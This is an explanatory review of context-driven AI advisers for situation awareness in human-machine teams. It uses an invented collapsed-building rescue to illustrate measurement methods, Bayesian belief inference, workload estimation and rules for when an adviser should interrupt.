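# Context-driven AI support for team performance and situation awareness in human-machine teams

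## What are situation awareness, human-machine teams and context-driven support?

Context-driven support is help from an AI system that tracks the state of a task, its setting and the people doing it, and adjusts its messages, displays or share of the work accordingly. Developers intend it for teams that work under time pressure and whose members each see only part of the problem, such as rescue crews, flight crews, surgical teams, military units and, more recently, people who supervise AI agents. It should help these teams coordinate and each member understand what is going on. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call this understanding situation awareness (SA).

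In an invented example, three people search a collapsed office building for survivors. The medic stabilises casualties. The engineer clears rubble and judges which floors and beams will hold. The transporter carries casualties out to the ambulances. They work in different rooms, talk by radio and chalk a mark on each door they have checked. An AI adviser receives their helmet video, their positions and the radio traffic, and keeps a map of the building. It can act only by sending a text message to one of the three or to all of them.

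Twenty minutes into the search, the medic is treating a man with a crushed leg at the far end of the east corridor. The engineer, halfway along the same corridor, notices a crack in a beam he passed earlier. The transporter is outside, about to come back in with the stretcher.

### The three levels of situation awareness

The term "situation awareness" was hardly used before Mica Endsley and a few others published on it in the late 1980s, according to *State-of-Science* (Stanton and colleagues, 2017). Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do in the near future.

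At level 1, the engineer sees that the crack has widened and that dust is falling from it. At level 2, he works out that a wall has shifted, the beam is carrying its load, and the corridor is no longer safe. At level 3, he expects the corridor to close within about ten minutes, with the medic and her patient on the wrong side. A person can reach one level and miss the next. The transporter, for example, might see the same crack and not realise that the corridor is unsafe. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* that the higher levels also direct the lower ones, so an engineer who expects a collapse will go and look at the next beam.

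### What a team has to know

The engineer now has good SA, but the team is still in trouble because the medic has heard nothing. Endsley defines team SA as the degree to which every member has the SA their responsibilities require. The National Academies committee stresses that it is not enough for someone on the team to have a piece of information if the member who needs it does not.

Shared SA is narrower. It is the degree to which team members have the same picture of what they both need to know. The medic and the transporter both need to know which casualty leaves first and by which exit. The engineer does not need to know the order of casualties, and the other two do not need his reasoning about loads. Telling everybody everything is therefore a poor way to raise team SA, and the committee wants displays that fit each role, partly to prevent overload. The same fact can also mean different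 things to different roles. In the committee's military example, an air operations officer reads a weather report for its effect on flights, and an army officer for its effect on troops and supply vehicles. A shared picture can also be wrong. If all three rescuers believe that the east stairs are open when they have collapsed, somebody could get hurt.

Authors define team SA differently. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, describe it as the combined awareness of all the members. By that definition, the engineer's knowledge of the beam would count towards team SA even if he never radioed it to anyone. Endsley's definition is more useful for judging an adviser whose whole job is to get information to the right person.

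A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines whose work towards a common goal is interdependent. A crack sensor wired to a siren doesn't qualify as a member, because nothing the crew does changes the siren's job. The adviser does qualify, though only modestly, because what it should send depends on what the three people are doing, and what they do next depends partly on what it sends. Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish automation, which runs its program whatever happens around it, from autonomy, which analyses information and adapts to the situation. They compare automation to a subordinate and autonomy to a teammate. A machine needs no intentions or loyalties to be part of a team, though, because interdependence depends on how the work is arranged.

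When people work with a machine, they have to keep track of it as well as the building. The National Academies committee separates awareness of the task (goals, plans, progress, who is responsible for what) from awareness of one's teammates and awareness of oneself, such as one's own fatigue. Suppose the adviser's map is based on video from before the beam moved. The engineer understands the building but doesn't know that the map is out of date. The medic doesn't know this either, so she wrongly takes the lack of a warning to mean that her way out is clear. The committee's list of what people need to know about an AI system includes its goals, the validity of its data, how confident it is, how able it is to do the task and what it will do next.

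The same division applies to the machine. The adviser may need a model of its human teammates, so that it doesn't text the medic while she is tying a tourniquet, and a model of its own limits. The committee calls the second model "AI self-awareness", a term that covers only tracking performance and capabilities and does not imply consciousness. When people and machines trade tasks during a mission, the team also has to monitor who is doing what. In older systems the division of labour was fixed, so people could store it in a mental model, their working picture of how a task, a machine or a teammate behaves. People who spend their time watching automation instead of doing the task can also lose track of the task, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

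Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, doubt that team SA can support work with AI agents as it does work within human crews. The theory assumes that teammates who share information will come to agree, and that their agreement will support coordinated action. But an agent that plans its own steps can change course after its supervisor has understood the plan. It can also give fluent explanations with little evidence behind them, and an update to its model or memory can change how it behaves while its name stays the same. A supervisor might therefore share the agent's understanding of the situation at each check and still have lost control of where the work is going. This argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it. It applies less to an adviser that can only send texts than to agents that act on their own for long periods.

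### How researchers measure it

Moens and colleagues found 38 tools for measuring SA in 14 systematic reviews, which drew on at least 477 studies. Evidence that the tools measure what they should is limited for most of them, and much of it comes from simulators. The reviews reported the setting for 25 of the tools, of which researchers had used 21 in simulation and 12 in real work.

The method with the most support is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participants cannot predict, asks them about the situation, and scores their answers against those of experts with full knowledge of it. In a simulated version of the rescue, the experimenter might ask the medic where the transporter is, whether the east corridor is safe and which exits will still be open in ten minutes, one question for each level of SA. Endsley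 (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, examined how often such techniques detect a difference in SA where theory predicts one. By Moens and colleagues' account, SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that administered it as intended. These figures are high, but they measure agreement with theory, and nobody had an independent way to confirm that the predicted differences existed.

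Researchers cannot freeze a real rescue, but they can ask questions one at a time while the work continues and record how quickly and correctly people answer. The best-known version of this method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), detected the predicted difference in only 64% of cases. Its scores also correlate with workload, which is a problem for a measure of awareness. The displays stay on, so participants can look up answers, and busy participants can postpone a question until things calm down. The questions may also disrupt the work. Of 15 studies that used SPAM, six showed harm to performance or workload, compared with none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such harm. Reviewers still disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive, largely because some count the interruption itself as intrusion.

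Asking people to rate their own awareness afterwards is easy and doesn't interrupt their work. The most popular questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), but most studies that compared its scores with answers to factual questions found no significant correlation. This makes sense in the rescue case, where the medic has no reason to lower her rating because she does not know about the beam. According to Moens and colleagues, Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. In one study that used a questionnaire to score accuracy and confidence separately, SART scores rose as confidence rose but fell as accuracy rose. Outcomes also affect the ratings, because a crew that got everybody out will tend to remember having understood the situation, whatever it knew at the time. An AI adviser that makes people feel well informed could therefore produce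 high self-ratings even if it left them no better informed, or worse informed.

A fourth way to measure SA is to observe behaviour. Trained observers can rate how a team gathers and passes on information, although in several of the medical rating scales they agree less about SA than about other skills. Eye trackers record where people look, which is relevant to level 1 SA but shows little about how they interpreted what they saw. Of ten studies that used both eye tracking and SAGAT or a variant, only four found a significant correlation between the two. Researchers also infer SA from response times and errors, which assumes that awareness leads directly to performance. Moens and colleagues reject that assumption. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) describes SA as a common requirement for military systems under test, with no single standard metric.

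### The dispute over the concept

Some of this trouble with measurement comes from a disagreement about what SA is and where it resides. Stanton and colleagues proposed in 2006 that it belongs to the whole system of people and tools. On this account, which Gao and colleagues largely adopt, the rescuers need compatible pictures of the situation rather than identical ones, and they need to pass each other the information that the next person can use. The chalk marks, the radio log and the adviser's map each contain part of the information the team relies on. An analyst who takes this view asks whether the news about the beam reached the medic from the engineer in time and, if not, where it stopped.

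Endsley applies the term only to people, arguing that a display can hold data but cannot be aware of anything. *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (Endsley, 2015) reviews the rival models and attributes criticisms of the three-level model to misreadings of it. The two camps mostly recommend different observations for assessing an AI adviser. Both are useful, because questioning the medic shows whether she knew, while tracing the messages shows why she did or did not.

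A harsher criticism is that the concept explains nothing. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that such "folk models" replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example was complacency, another popular diagnosis for people who work with automation. They proposed that researchers focus more on characteristics of performance and less on inferred states of mind.

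Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, criticises both SA itself and its use after accidents. Suppose the corridor collapses and injures the medic, and an investigator writes that she "lost situation awareness". The investigator infers this loss from her staying in the corridor, then uses it to explain why she stayed. For Dekker, the phrase means only that the investigator now knows more than the medic did then, which anybody can establish in hindsight. He reports that 85% of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's reports in 1996 referred to a loss of SA, and describes a criminal case in which the prosecution treated such a loss as negligence.

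In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015) replied that Dekker would be right if SA were a part that breaks inside one person, but argued that systems, not individuals, lose SA. This answers the complaint about blame better than the one about circularity, since "the system lost awareness" can explain as little as "the medic lost awareness" unless somebody identifies which message failed to arrive. SAGAT avoids this circularity because it measures what people know before anyone knows the task's outcome.

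Defenders of the concept also argue that it can be refuted, because if SA matters, measures of it should predict performance. The National Academies committee cites 47 studies, collected by Endsley, in which they did predict it. But Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that Endsley had used statistical significance to score and select results, which inflates the apparent link. In a meta-analysis without that filter, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, with a plausible range for individual effects from −0.15 to 0.60. At that average, differences in SA account for about 7% of the differences in performance. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the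 association as "moderate", which may be close to the 2022 estimate, since researchers commonly use that word for correlations of around 0.3.

SA is linked to performance, but the link is too weak to rely on. An adviser that improves SA in an experiment does not necessarily improve the rescue, as Bakdash and colleagues warn. The concept is useful for asking who knew what at a given moment, but much less useful for explaining what caused an accident.

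### Where "context-driven AI" comes from

The label "context-driven" comes from the US Army Research Laboratory and its Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a programme that brought Army researchers together with universities and industry. Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2017) wrote of "context-driven autonomy" in *Challenges with Incorporating Context into Human-Robot Teaming*. They observed that a robot and a soldier in the same circumstances will often decide differently, and that soldiers lose trust in a robot that doesn't act as they expect. Context was meant to help the robot make better decisions. If it recognises what kind of room it is in, it can predict which objects it will find there, and if it takes account of terrain and weather, it can plan a safer route. Context should also make the robot's decisions easier to follow, because the robot can report them in terms that people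 use.

Schaefer, Oh and colleagues (2019) used the term "context-driven AI" in *Integrating Context into Artificial Intelligence*. Context means information about the setting, the mission and the people that changes how data should be read or what action is right. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Scientists help Soldiers figure out what robots know* (2019) names three kinds. In the collapsed building, environmental context includes the cracked beam and the blocked stairs. Mission context includes the rule that the worst injured leave first and the time the crew has left. Social context includes the fact that the medic is busy and the transporter has not answered the last two calls. The laboratory acknowledged that researchers did not agree on what counts as context, let alone on how a machine should represent it.

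An ordinary alarm would send "structural hazard, east corridor" to all three rescuers as soon as the crack passed some threshold. A context-driven adviser might instead tell the medic at once that she has about ten minutes, tell the transporter before he sets off to use the west entrance, and send nothing to the engineer, who found the crack. Each of the adviser's messages is an intervention, a step by which an AI adviser tries to change what a team does.

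In a military example from Schaefer and colleagues, a soldier reports a hostile threat in the target area, and the robot changes its route, makes finding the enemy its main objective and guides its teammates so that they stay hidden. They add that if the robot does not explain its reasons, its new behaviour may look ambiguous or wrong to the soldiers beside it. An adaptive system therefore needs transparency, which means showing what it is doing, why, what it expects next and how sure it is.

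The 2019 article describes three intended benefits of context-driven AI: better SA, calibrated trust and better team performance. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine about as much as its reliability in the situation warrants, so that they follow good advice and check doubtful advice. The article presents context-driven AI as important for what future robots should be able to support. The 2017 paper describes three studies that were still under way: a task in which people and a robot together clear boxes from a room, a simulation of how soldiers judge a robot that misreads its context, and a trial of driverless vehicles at Fort Bragg, the only one of the three in a real working environment.

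Each benefit needs its own test, because a system can deliver one without the others. A text about the beam improves the medic's SA even if she stays with her patient and the rescue goes no differently. The crew may trust the adviser too much after a run of good advice. A crew that obeys every message may get people out faster but understand less of what is happening around it.

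## How does a system work out what a team is doing and what it needs?

In the collapsed building, the software adviser receives coordinates, three helmet videos and a noisy radio channel. None of these directly shows that the medic has missed the news about the beam, so the adviser has to infer it in stages. It turns raw signals into events, events into activities, and activities into estimates of what each person wants, knows and can take in. A mistake at an early stage carries through to the later ones.

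### From raw data to activities

Researchers often start with games, where the early stages take almost no effort. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), in which participants carried out simulated rescues in the building game Minecraft. The game logs where each player stands, which victims are on the screen and what the player puts down.

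A real building has no such log, so the adviser would have to get the same facts from video, position sensors and speech. Background noise and varied accents make military radio speech especially hard for software to recognise, although neural networks have helped, according to *Actively Building Context (ABC)*, a report for the US Air Force (Norberg, Gluck and Seale, 2023). The system must also convert the transcript into a form that other programs can use. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot build a structure together from coloured pieces. One model turns the person's speech into text, and another extracts the action, the piece and the coordinates from any suggestion in the text.

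Activity recognition groups events into things that people do. If the medic has not moved for three minutes and her camera points at a casualty, she is probably treating him. The hidden Markov model, a common method, assumes that a person is always doing one of several activities that the software cannot observe directly. Each activity tends to produce certain signals and to lead to certain other activities, and the software finds the sequence that best accounts for the signals. If the medic looks up for a second, the model still classifies her as treating the casualty, because people seldom stop treating a patient for one second and then start again.

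Goals are harder to infer. An engineer who clears rubble from a doorway may want to reach a casualty or to open an exit, and the software has to compare how well each goal would explain what he does next. Knowledge is even less evident from what people do. Norberg and colleagues start from a rule of thumb people use with each other, that anyone who was present when somebody announced a fact probably knows it. In their conceptual model, the fact then becomes less accessible to that person as time passes, and more accessible if it is striking or comes up often.

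### Two ways to represent context

The software also needs a way to store what it has inferred, and in 2017 Schaefer and colleagues distinguished two. The first treats context as a discrete variable, a label such as "indoors" or "outdoors" that selects the relevant part of a larger model. When the label is "indoors", a robot looks for doors and desks and ignores trees. The second treats context as a probability distribution over concepts. The robot might give a room a 0.7 chance of being an office and a 0.3 chance of being a storeroom, and expect desks and shelving in proportion to those probabilities.

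A label saves computation, but a wrong label makes the robot use the wrong part of the model. A distribution keeps the less likely option available until more evidence comes in, but somebody has to supply or learn all the probabilities. Designers can combine the two by attaching a probability to each label, though they still have to decide how specific the concepts should be. Schaefer and colleagues note that "outdoors" is enough for some missions, while others need "forested" or a specific location. In conversation, context looks more like a history of what has happened than a choice between parts of a model.

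They expected any fixed list of contexts to fail on long missions among people. A robot can learn to tell apart the contexts on its list, but it will eventually encounter places, missions and human activities that the list doesn't include. People learn new contexts as they go, and a robot would have to do the same. How a robot could learn them from sensor data was an open question.

Suppose the software adviser's list of activities is searching, treating, clearing and carrying, and the engineer starts propping up the beam with a door. The adviser has to classify this as one of the four, most likely clearing. Giving each activity a probability would not help, because the probabilities would still add up to one across four wrong answers. The argument is convincing, but Schaefer and colleagues offered no experiment showing how quickly a fixed list becomes inadequate.

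### The context engine

*A General Context-Aware Framework for Improved Human-System Interactions* (Pfautz, Ganberg and colleagues, 2015) describes how to build a store of context and connect it to the rest of a system. The design has three functions. Capture collects explicit data, such as sensor readings and mouse clicks, and uses it to infer implicit information, such as the user's state. Analysis works out goals and intentions and forecasts what will happen. Augmentation responds, for example by removing clutter from a display, recommending an action or offering to automate a task.

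The context engine at the centre of the design stores the situation as a graph. Each entity has a type, attributes and typed relationships with other entities. In the rescue, the medic would be an entity of the type "person" with the attribute "busy", linked to the casualty by "treats" and to the east corridor by "is in". The engine loads slowly changing data, such as a floor plan, in batches and receives live data as a stream of changes. When the engineer reports the crack, the engine records the change, runs any algorithms that the change triggers and notifies the applications that subscribe to changes of that kind.

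The engine also keeps every past value, which helps the adviser work out who knows what. If the transporter reported a blocked passage at 14:05, the adviser can look up whether the medic's radio was on at that time, which it could not tell from the radio's current state.

Pfautz and colleagues warn that collecting more data without a way to judge its value only adds noise. They choose variables by how easily a system can observe them and how much they affect decisions. To find such variables, they suggest asking experts about their work and listening for "it depends", since the answer then probably depends on context.

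The article describes an engine meant for developers to reuse in many fields, but acknowledges that an algorithm written for one field's model might not work with another's. Its example application recommends information to analysts based on their searches, mouse movements and reading times. The article is useful as a blueprint, but it doesn't measure the quality of the recommendations or provide evidence that the inferred context is correct, and it leaves evaluation to future work.

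### Estimating what each person believes

The adviser can recognise that the medic is heading for a dead end only if it records both where the rubble is and where she believes it is. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others "theory of mind". A Bayesian theory-of-mind adviser lists the beliefs each person might hold, predicts how someone with each belief would act, and raises the probability of the beliefs whose predicted actions match what the person does.

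Suppose that rubble has blocked the north passage and the transporter has reported this by radio. The medic did not acknowledge the call, so the adviser puts the chance that she does not know at 0.3. She then walks towards the passage. Someone who did not know about the rubble would do this with a probability of 0.9, and someone who did know with a probability of 0.2, perhaps to look for casualties beside it. (All these numbers are invented.) Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for a medic who does not know and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for a medic who does. The new probability that she does not know is

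0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

One observation has more than doubled the estimated probability that she doesn't know about the rubble, to 0.66, but there is still about a one-in-three chance that she does. Whether 0.66 is high enough to justify texting her is a separate decision. In *MindHelper* (2026), for example, a simulated robot that has inferred a false belief does nothing until that belief delays the person.

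The estimate can come out too high if the software counts the same act several times. If it treated three successive seconds of the medic's walk as three independent observations, the estimate would rise above 0.97, even though she has made only one decision.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023) built such a program, ToMCAT, and ran it on recorded ASIST missions without advising the players. In each mission, a team of three searched a collapsed office building in Minecraft for 15 minutes and could leave numbered markers near the rooms. For two of the players, marker 1 meant that a room had no victims and marker 2 meant that it had ordinary victims. The third player's legend swapped these meanings, and the experimenters did not tell the team that the legends might differ. ToMCAT had to work out which player had the swapped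 legend.

ToMCAT estimates, for each second of a mission, whether each player has a victim in mind. It assumes that players notice every victim on their screens and keep it in mind for about five seconds. A player who places marker 2 beside a victim is probably using the majority's legend, or the swapped one if there is no victim there. ToMCAT also estimates which legend the team has adopted, because players sometimes abandon their own. This can lead to mistakes at first. In one mission, player 1 used marker 2 in the majority's way, but ToMCAT attributed this to a team agreement and raised its estimate of the probability that player 1 had the swapped legend. It corrected the mistake after more markers were placed.

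ToMCAT had to identify which player held a false belief. It was told in advance that exactly one player did and what the belief was, which no adviser in a real rescue would know. In cross-validation on 52 missions, it was right 65% of the time on missions held back from its training, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 further missions it scored 41%, or about five correct, compared with four for guessing. Human observers did no better than chance on those 12. The method can evidently work when players leave enough evidence, but 12 missions are too few to show how often it does.

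*Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) describes a way to keep one person's knowledge out of the model of another. A separate Bayesian program models each team member and receives only the messages that person receives. If the transporter's report never reached the medic, the medic's model doesn't include it. Each program also estimates what the other team members believe.

An adviser can even do without a map. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, built one for ASIST that receives only measures of teamwork from other groups' software, such as the players' anxiety, their trust in each other and their progress on joint activities. From these it estimates qualities such as coordination and motivation. Progress on joint activities raises the estimate of coordination, because a well-coordinated team should get further with them.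 Such an adviser would be easier to adapt to a different task, but it would have no information about the rubble. Its developers set the strength of the links in the model from background knowledge and, by their own account, "significant guesswork", so its estimates could be wrong even though Bayes' rule combines the numbers correctly.

### Estimating workload from the body

Whether the medic can take in a message also depends on her workload, meaning how much of her limited attention her task demands. Software can estimate workload from heart activity, skin conductance, breathing, pupil size, eye movements and facial expression, all of which tend to change when a task gets harder.

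*REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) recorded these signals from 83 people in a driving simulator, two commercial video games and a laboratory memory test, and trained neural networks to distinguish high from low load in 40-second stretches of data. The labels were based on task difficulty, so the networks estimated the task's demands, which may differ from how strained a particular person was. In driving and one of the games, "low load" meant resting, so the networks may partly have learned to distinguish activity from rest.

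The main score is the chance that a network rates a random high-load period above a random low-load one, so guessing would score 0.5. A combination of body signals, eye tracking and facial expression scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for eye tracking alone and 0.62 for body signals alone. The best signal depended on the task. Facial expression scored 0.88 in driving but about 0.5 in the games, while pupil size scored 0.80 in the memory test and 0.64 in driving. Faster assessments were also less accurate. One type of network scored 0.82 with 90 seconds of data and 0.74 with five seconds.

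The networks did much worse outside their training conditions. When Oppelt and colleagues left driving out of the training data, the score on driving fell from 0.88 to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. The networks were also far too overconfident on driving, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 7 to 45 percentage points. When the researchers instead left out everyone in the gaming study, scores on the two games fell to 0.52 and 0.58.

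Using a workload estimator on a rescue crew would mean applying it to both new people and a new task. Climbing stairs and lifting rubble also raise crew members' heart rates, whatever their mental load. On this evidence, the estimator would need training data from crews doing the actual job.

### What language models have changed

According to *ProAgent* (2025), early assistants that offered help without being asked followed rules that programmers had written in advance. Large language models can interpret remarks and scenes that no programmer anticipated, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers began to use them at almost every stage of inferring what a team is doing and what it needs.

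The most obvious gain is in analysing speech. ToMCAT did not use what the players said to each other, although a speech recogniser had transcribed it. In *Integrating Virtual Reality and Large Language Models for Team-Based Non-Technical Skills Training* (2026), a language model finds examples of SA, decision making, communication and leadership in the transcript of a simulated operation, and attributes each to a member of the surgical team. Raut, Paromita and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the feasibility of Large Language Models for detecting micro-behaviors*, tried something similar with conversations from simulated space missions.

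Models can also use other kinds of data once software has put them into words. *TeamLLM* (Romero, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a group's sensor data in ordinary language so that a model can predict how the members will coordinate. *ContextAgent* (2025) uses video and sound from smart glasses and earphones to judge whether the wearer needs help, but it is a personal assistant and does not track a team.

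Language models can also supply the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs. In the worked example, somebody had to decide that an uninformed medic would take the passage with probability 0.9. ToMCAT learned such numbers from dozens of missions, and Pynadath and colleagues partly guessed theirs. In the building task, Mangalindan and colleagues gave the person and the robot different target views of the structure, and neither could see the other's. For each of four possible human targets, a language model predicts what a person with that target would do. It then rates how well the person's actual moves match the prediction, and these ratings serve as the likelihoods.

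Each target starts with a probability of 0.25, and the average probability of the correct target rose after both updates. The pairs needed an average of 5.2 steps with this inference and 6.4 without it. Only five people took part, all graduate students, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In *AutoToM* (2025), the language model also decides which beliefs and goals to consider. According to the paper, the model sometimes proposes irrelevant ones and can misjudge likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar.

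Language models are uneven at tracking what people believe. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested two families of open research models, Olmo2 and Pythia, on stories that require tracking a character's beliefs. Large models with enough training did better than chance. But verbs such as "thinks" made the models more likely to attribute a false belief even to characters whose beliefs were true. An adviser with this flaw might take "she thinks the north passage is open" in the radio traffic as a sign that she is mistaken, even when the passage is open. The best models of 2026 are much stronger than Olmo2 and Pythia, so these error rates do not apply to them, but developers should still test for the flaw.

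### How inference fails

Software tends to fit unfamiliar behaviour into the categories it already has. One of the Minecraft players used marker 2 to keep track of rooms with rubble to clear. ToMCAT's model didn't include this use, so the system treated the markers as evidence that the player had the swapped legend.

Missing data causes other errors. ToMCAT was often wrong about teams that barely used the markers, because they gave it almost no evidence. An adviser used on real missions would also lose signals partway through. In *REVELIO*, networks trained on fewer sensors scored lower, but a network trained with an eye tracker might do even worse if it suddenly lost that signal. If dust covers the medic's camera as she passes the rubble, the adviser will have no record that she saw it and may infer that she does not know about it.

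Speech can also leave out context. Norberg and colleagues point out that military speakers may do this on purpose, for security, and suggest giving the software access to mission briefings. Even a full transcript omits what people can see. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) therefore compares a language model's account of team members' beliefs with those of two kinds of human reader, one of whom has also seen video of the setting.

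Even with perfect sensors, a system can misread behaviour that fits several intentions. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, compared software with human observers at inferring which of three kinds of training each of 57 Minecraft players had received. Three programs were right 64% to 80% of the time, according to their developers. The observers were right 62% of the time, and guessing would have been right 33% of the time. The programs had an advantage because they used game logs and survey answers, while the observers watched each video only once.

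Some of the observers' mistakes would be hard for anyone to avoid. One player had learned that badly injured victims were worth more points but rescued whichever victims they reached first, so they looked untrained. Another looked trained because they rescued only the badly injured for the first five minutes of each mission, though they had not learned about the points. That player may have noticed that these victims would soon die.

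The medic's walk is ambiguous in the same way. If someone is calling for help from beside the rubble, a medic who knows about the blockage might still go there with a probability of, say, 0.6 instead of 0.2. The probability that she doesn't know is then 0.27/0.69, or about 0.39, so the adviser should conclude that she probably does know, but it must have detected the call to work this out.

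## How does the system decide what to change and when to interrupt?

The adviser in the collapsed building has estimated a 0.66 probability that the medic doesn't know about the rubble in the north passage. It can text her, text the whole crew, wait or send nothing. Other context-driven systems have more options because they also control displays, vehicles or part of the work itself.

### What a system can change

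Most early research on adaptive systems dealt with how to divide work between person and machine. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) widened the scope to include what information people get, how they get it and when tasks happen.

Changing the information on a display is one of the simpler adaptations. A car's navigation system can show every street when the driver is moving slowly through a city, and a wider area on a fast rural road. A system that removes clutter, like the one Pfautz and colleagues designed, may also remove something the person later needs.

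A system can also change the form and timing of messages. Airliners hold back minor warnings during takeoff and landing. Feigh and colleagues describe a program called the Communications Scheduler, which detects when a soldier's workload is high, then sorts incoming messages and holds them for the soldier to fetch when there is time. A system might also switch from text to speech for someone whose eyes are busy.

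Choosing who receives a message matters more in a team than for a single user. Norberg and colleagues propose a communications agent that would use its record of who already knows what to decide how much detail each person needs. Someone who missed a briefing would get a fuller message than someone who attended it.

Reassigning tasks is a bigger step. In one naval design, the software classifies routine targets and leaves the difficult ones to the operator. This saves the operator work but adds the work of monitoring the software and coordinating with it. Feigh and colleagues point out that the person accountable for the result may no longer be the one doing the task.

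Finally, a system can change how much it does without being asked. *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003), a NASA report, reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests an action, carries out its suggestion if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time. At the highest level, it acts alone and ignores the human. Changing the level can confuse people even when the tasks stay the same, because their mental model of the system includes whether it waits for approval before acting.

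### What sets off a change

Designers have to specify a trigger, the condition that makes the system change its behaviour. An obvious choice is an event in the task. In a 1985 design for electronic warfare, the detection of an anti-aircraft radar started an aircraft's defensive measures. Such triggers are fast and easy to explain, but someone has to anticipate the events. According to *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, it is impractical to foresee and assess all the conditions that might affect an operator. An event trigger also doesn't depend on how the person is coping, so a rested engineer and an exhausted one would get the same help.

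A system can instead measure performance and step in when it drops. Prinzel cites an experiment in which air traffic controllers received help according to how well they did on a secondary task. But somebody has to start doing badly before the system helps. In a rescue, there may also be little to measure until something has gone wrong.

Estimated workload could give earlier notice, and it is the reason researchers most often give for shifting work between people and machines. But *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* acknowledges that "too high" and "too low" are difficult to define concretely. According to Feigh and colleagues, adaptive systems have successfully used brain-wave recordings in simple tracking tasks, though developers had to keep retuning the methods for each person. The workload networks in *REVELIO* similarly failed on new people and new tasks.

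A model of the task allows the system to compare what people are doing with what they should be doing at that stage. SEDAR, a program for roof designers, inferred the current design task from the objects the designer selected and adjusted its criticisms to that task. Identifying a person's current task without constantly asking is difficult. People also depart from plans for good reasons. If the model specified clearing rubble at that stage, an engineer who stopped to prop up a beam would appear to have made a mistake.

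The most basic trigger is a schedule that alternates a task between human and machine at fixed intervals. It needs no sensors and people can predict it, but it may hand work back during an emergency. Studies have found both benefits and drawbacks to short cycles, and Feigh and colleagues report that researchers see limited use for time triggers used alone.

Designers often combine triggers. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, CODA, that considers traffic, task load and the controller's readiness. It uses short-term forecasts as well as current values, so it can offer help before a busy period begins. If the forecasts are good, this addresses the complaint that triggers react too late.

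### Why help can switch on and off

Triggers based on a measurement need a threshold. According to *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (2022), the threshold largely determines how often a system adapts, and designers who don't understand its effects risk setting it arbitrarily.

A single threshold can also make the system switch back and forth. Suppose software takes over the engineer's written log whenever his estimated workload exceeds 70 out of 100, which lowers his workload by 15 points. A difficult stretch pushes his workload to 75. The software takes the log, his workload falls to 60, and the software hands the log back because 60 is below the threshold. His workload returns to 75 and the cycle starts again. Noise in the measurements can cause the same switching when his workload is close to 70. Each switch also takes some of his attention, because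 he has to work out whether he or the software is keeping the log.

The remedy is to set separate thresholds for starting and stopping help, an approach called hysteresis. If help starts at 70 and stops at 50, it continues when the engineer's workload drops from 75 to 60. Because the help lowers workload by 15 points, it stops only when the workload without help would be below 65. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the effect of the help, plus a margin for noise.

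With a wide gap, the machine keeps the task for longer than the person needs, so the person gets less practice at it. Designers can also require a minimum time between changes, but this delays help if conditions suddenly get worse. Veyrié and colleagues want stable triggers because oscillating or unexpected changes may undermine trust and make it unclear who is accountable. Feigh and colleagues observe that researchers have studied when to start help more than when to end it, even though unexpected autopilot disengagements have caused accidents.

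### When a message is worth the interruption

Deciding whether to interrupt somebody is a problem of costs and benefits under uncertainty. Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), proposed that software should act unasked only when the expected value of acting is higher than that of doing nothing. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. For a message, the simplest version of the rule is to interrupt when

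probability that the message is needed × benefit if it is needed > cost of the interruption

Suppose the medic is 30 seconds' walk from the blocked passage. If she doesn't know about the rubble, she will walk there and back for nothing, so a warning would save her 60 seconds. With a 0.66 chance that she needs it, the message is worth 0.66 × 60, or about 40 seconds. Reading a text costs each person 15 seconds. The other two rescuers have no use for this one, because the transporter reported the blockage himself and the engineer is not going that way. (These numbers are all invented.)

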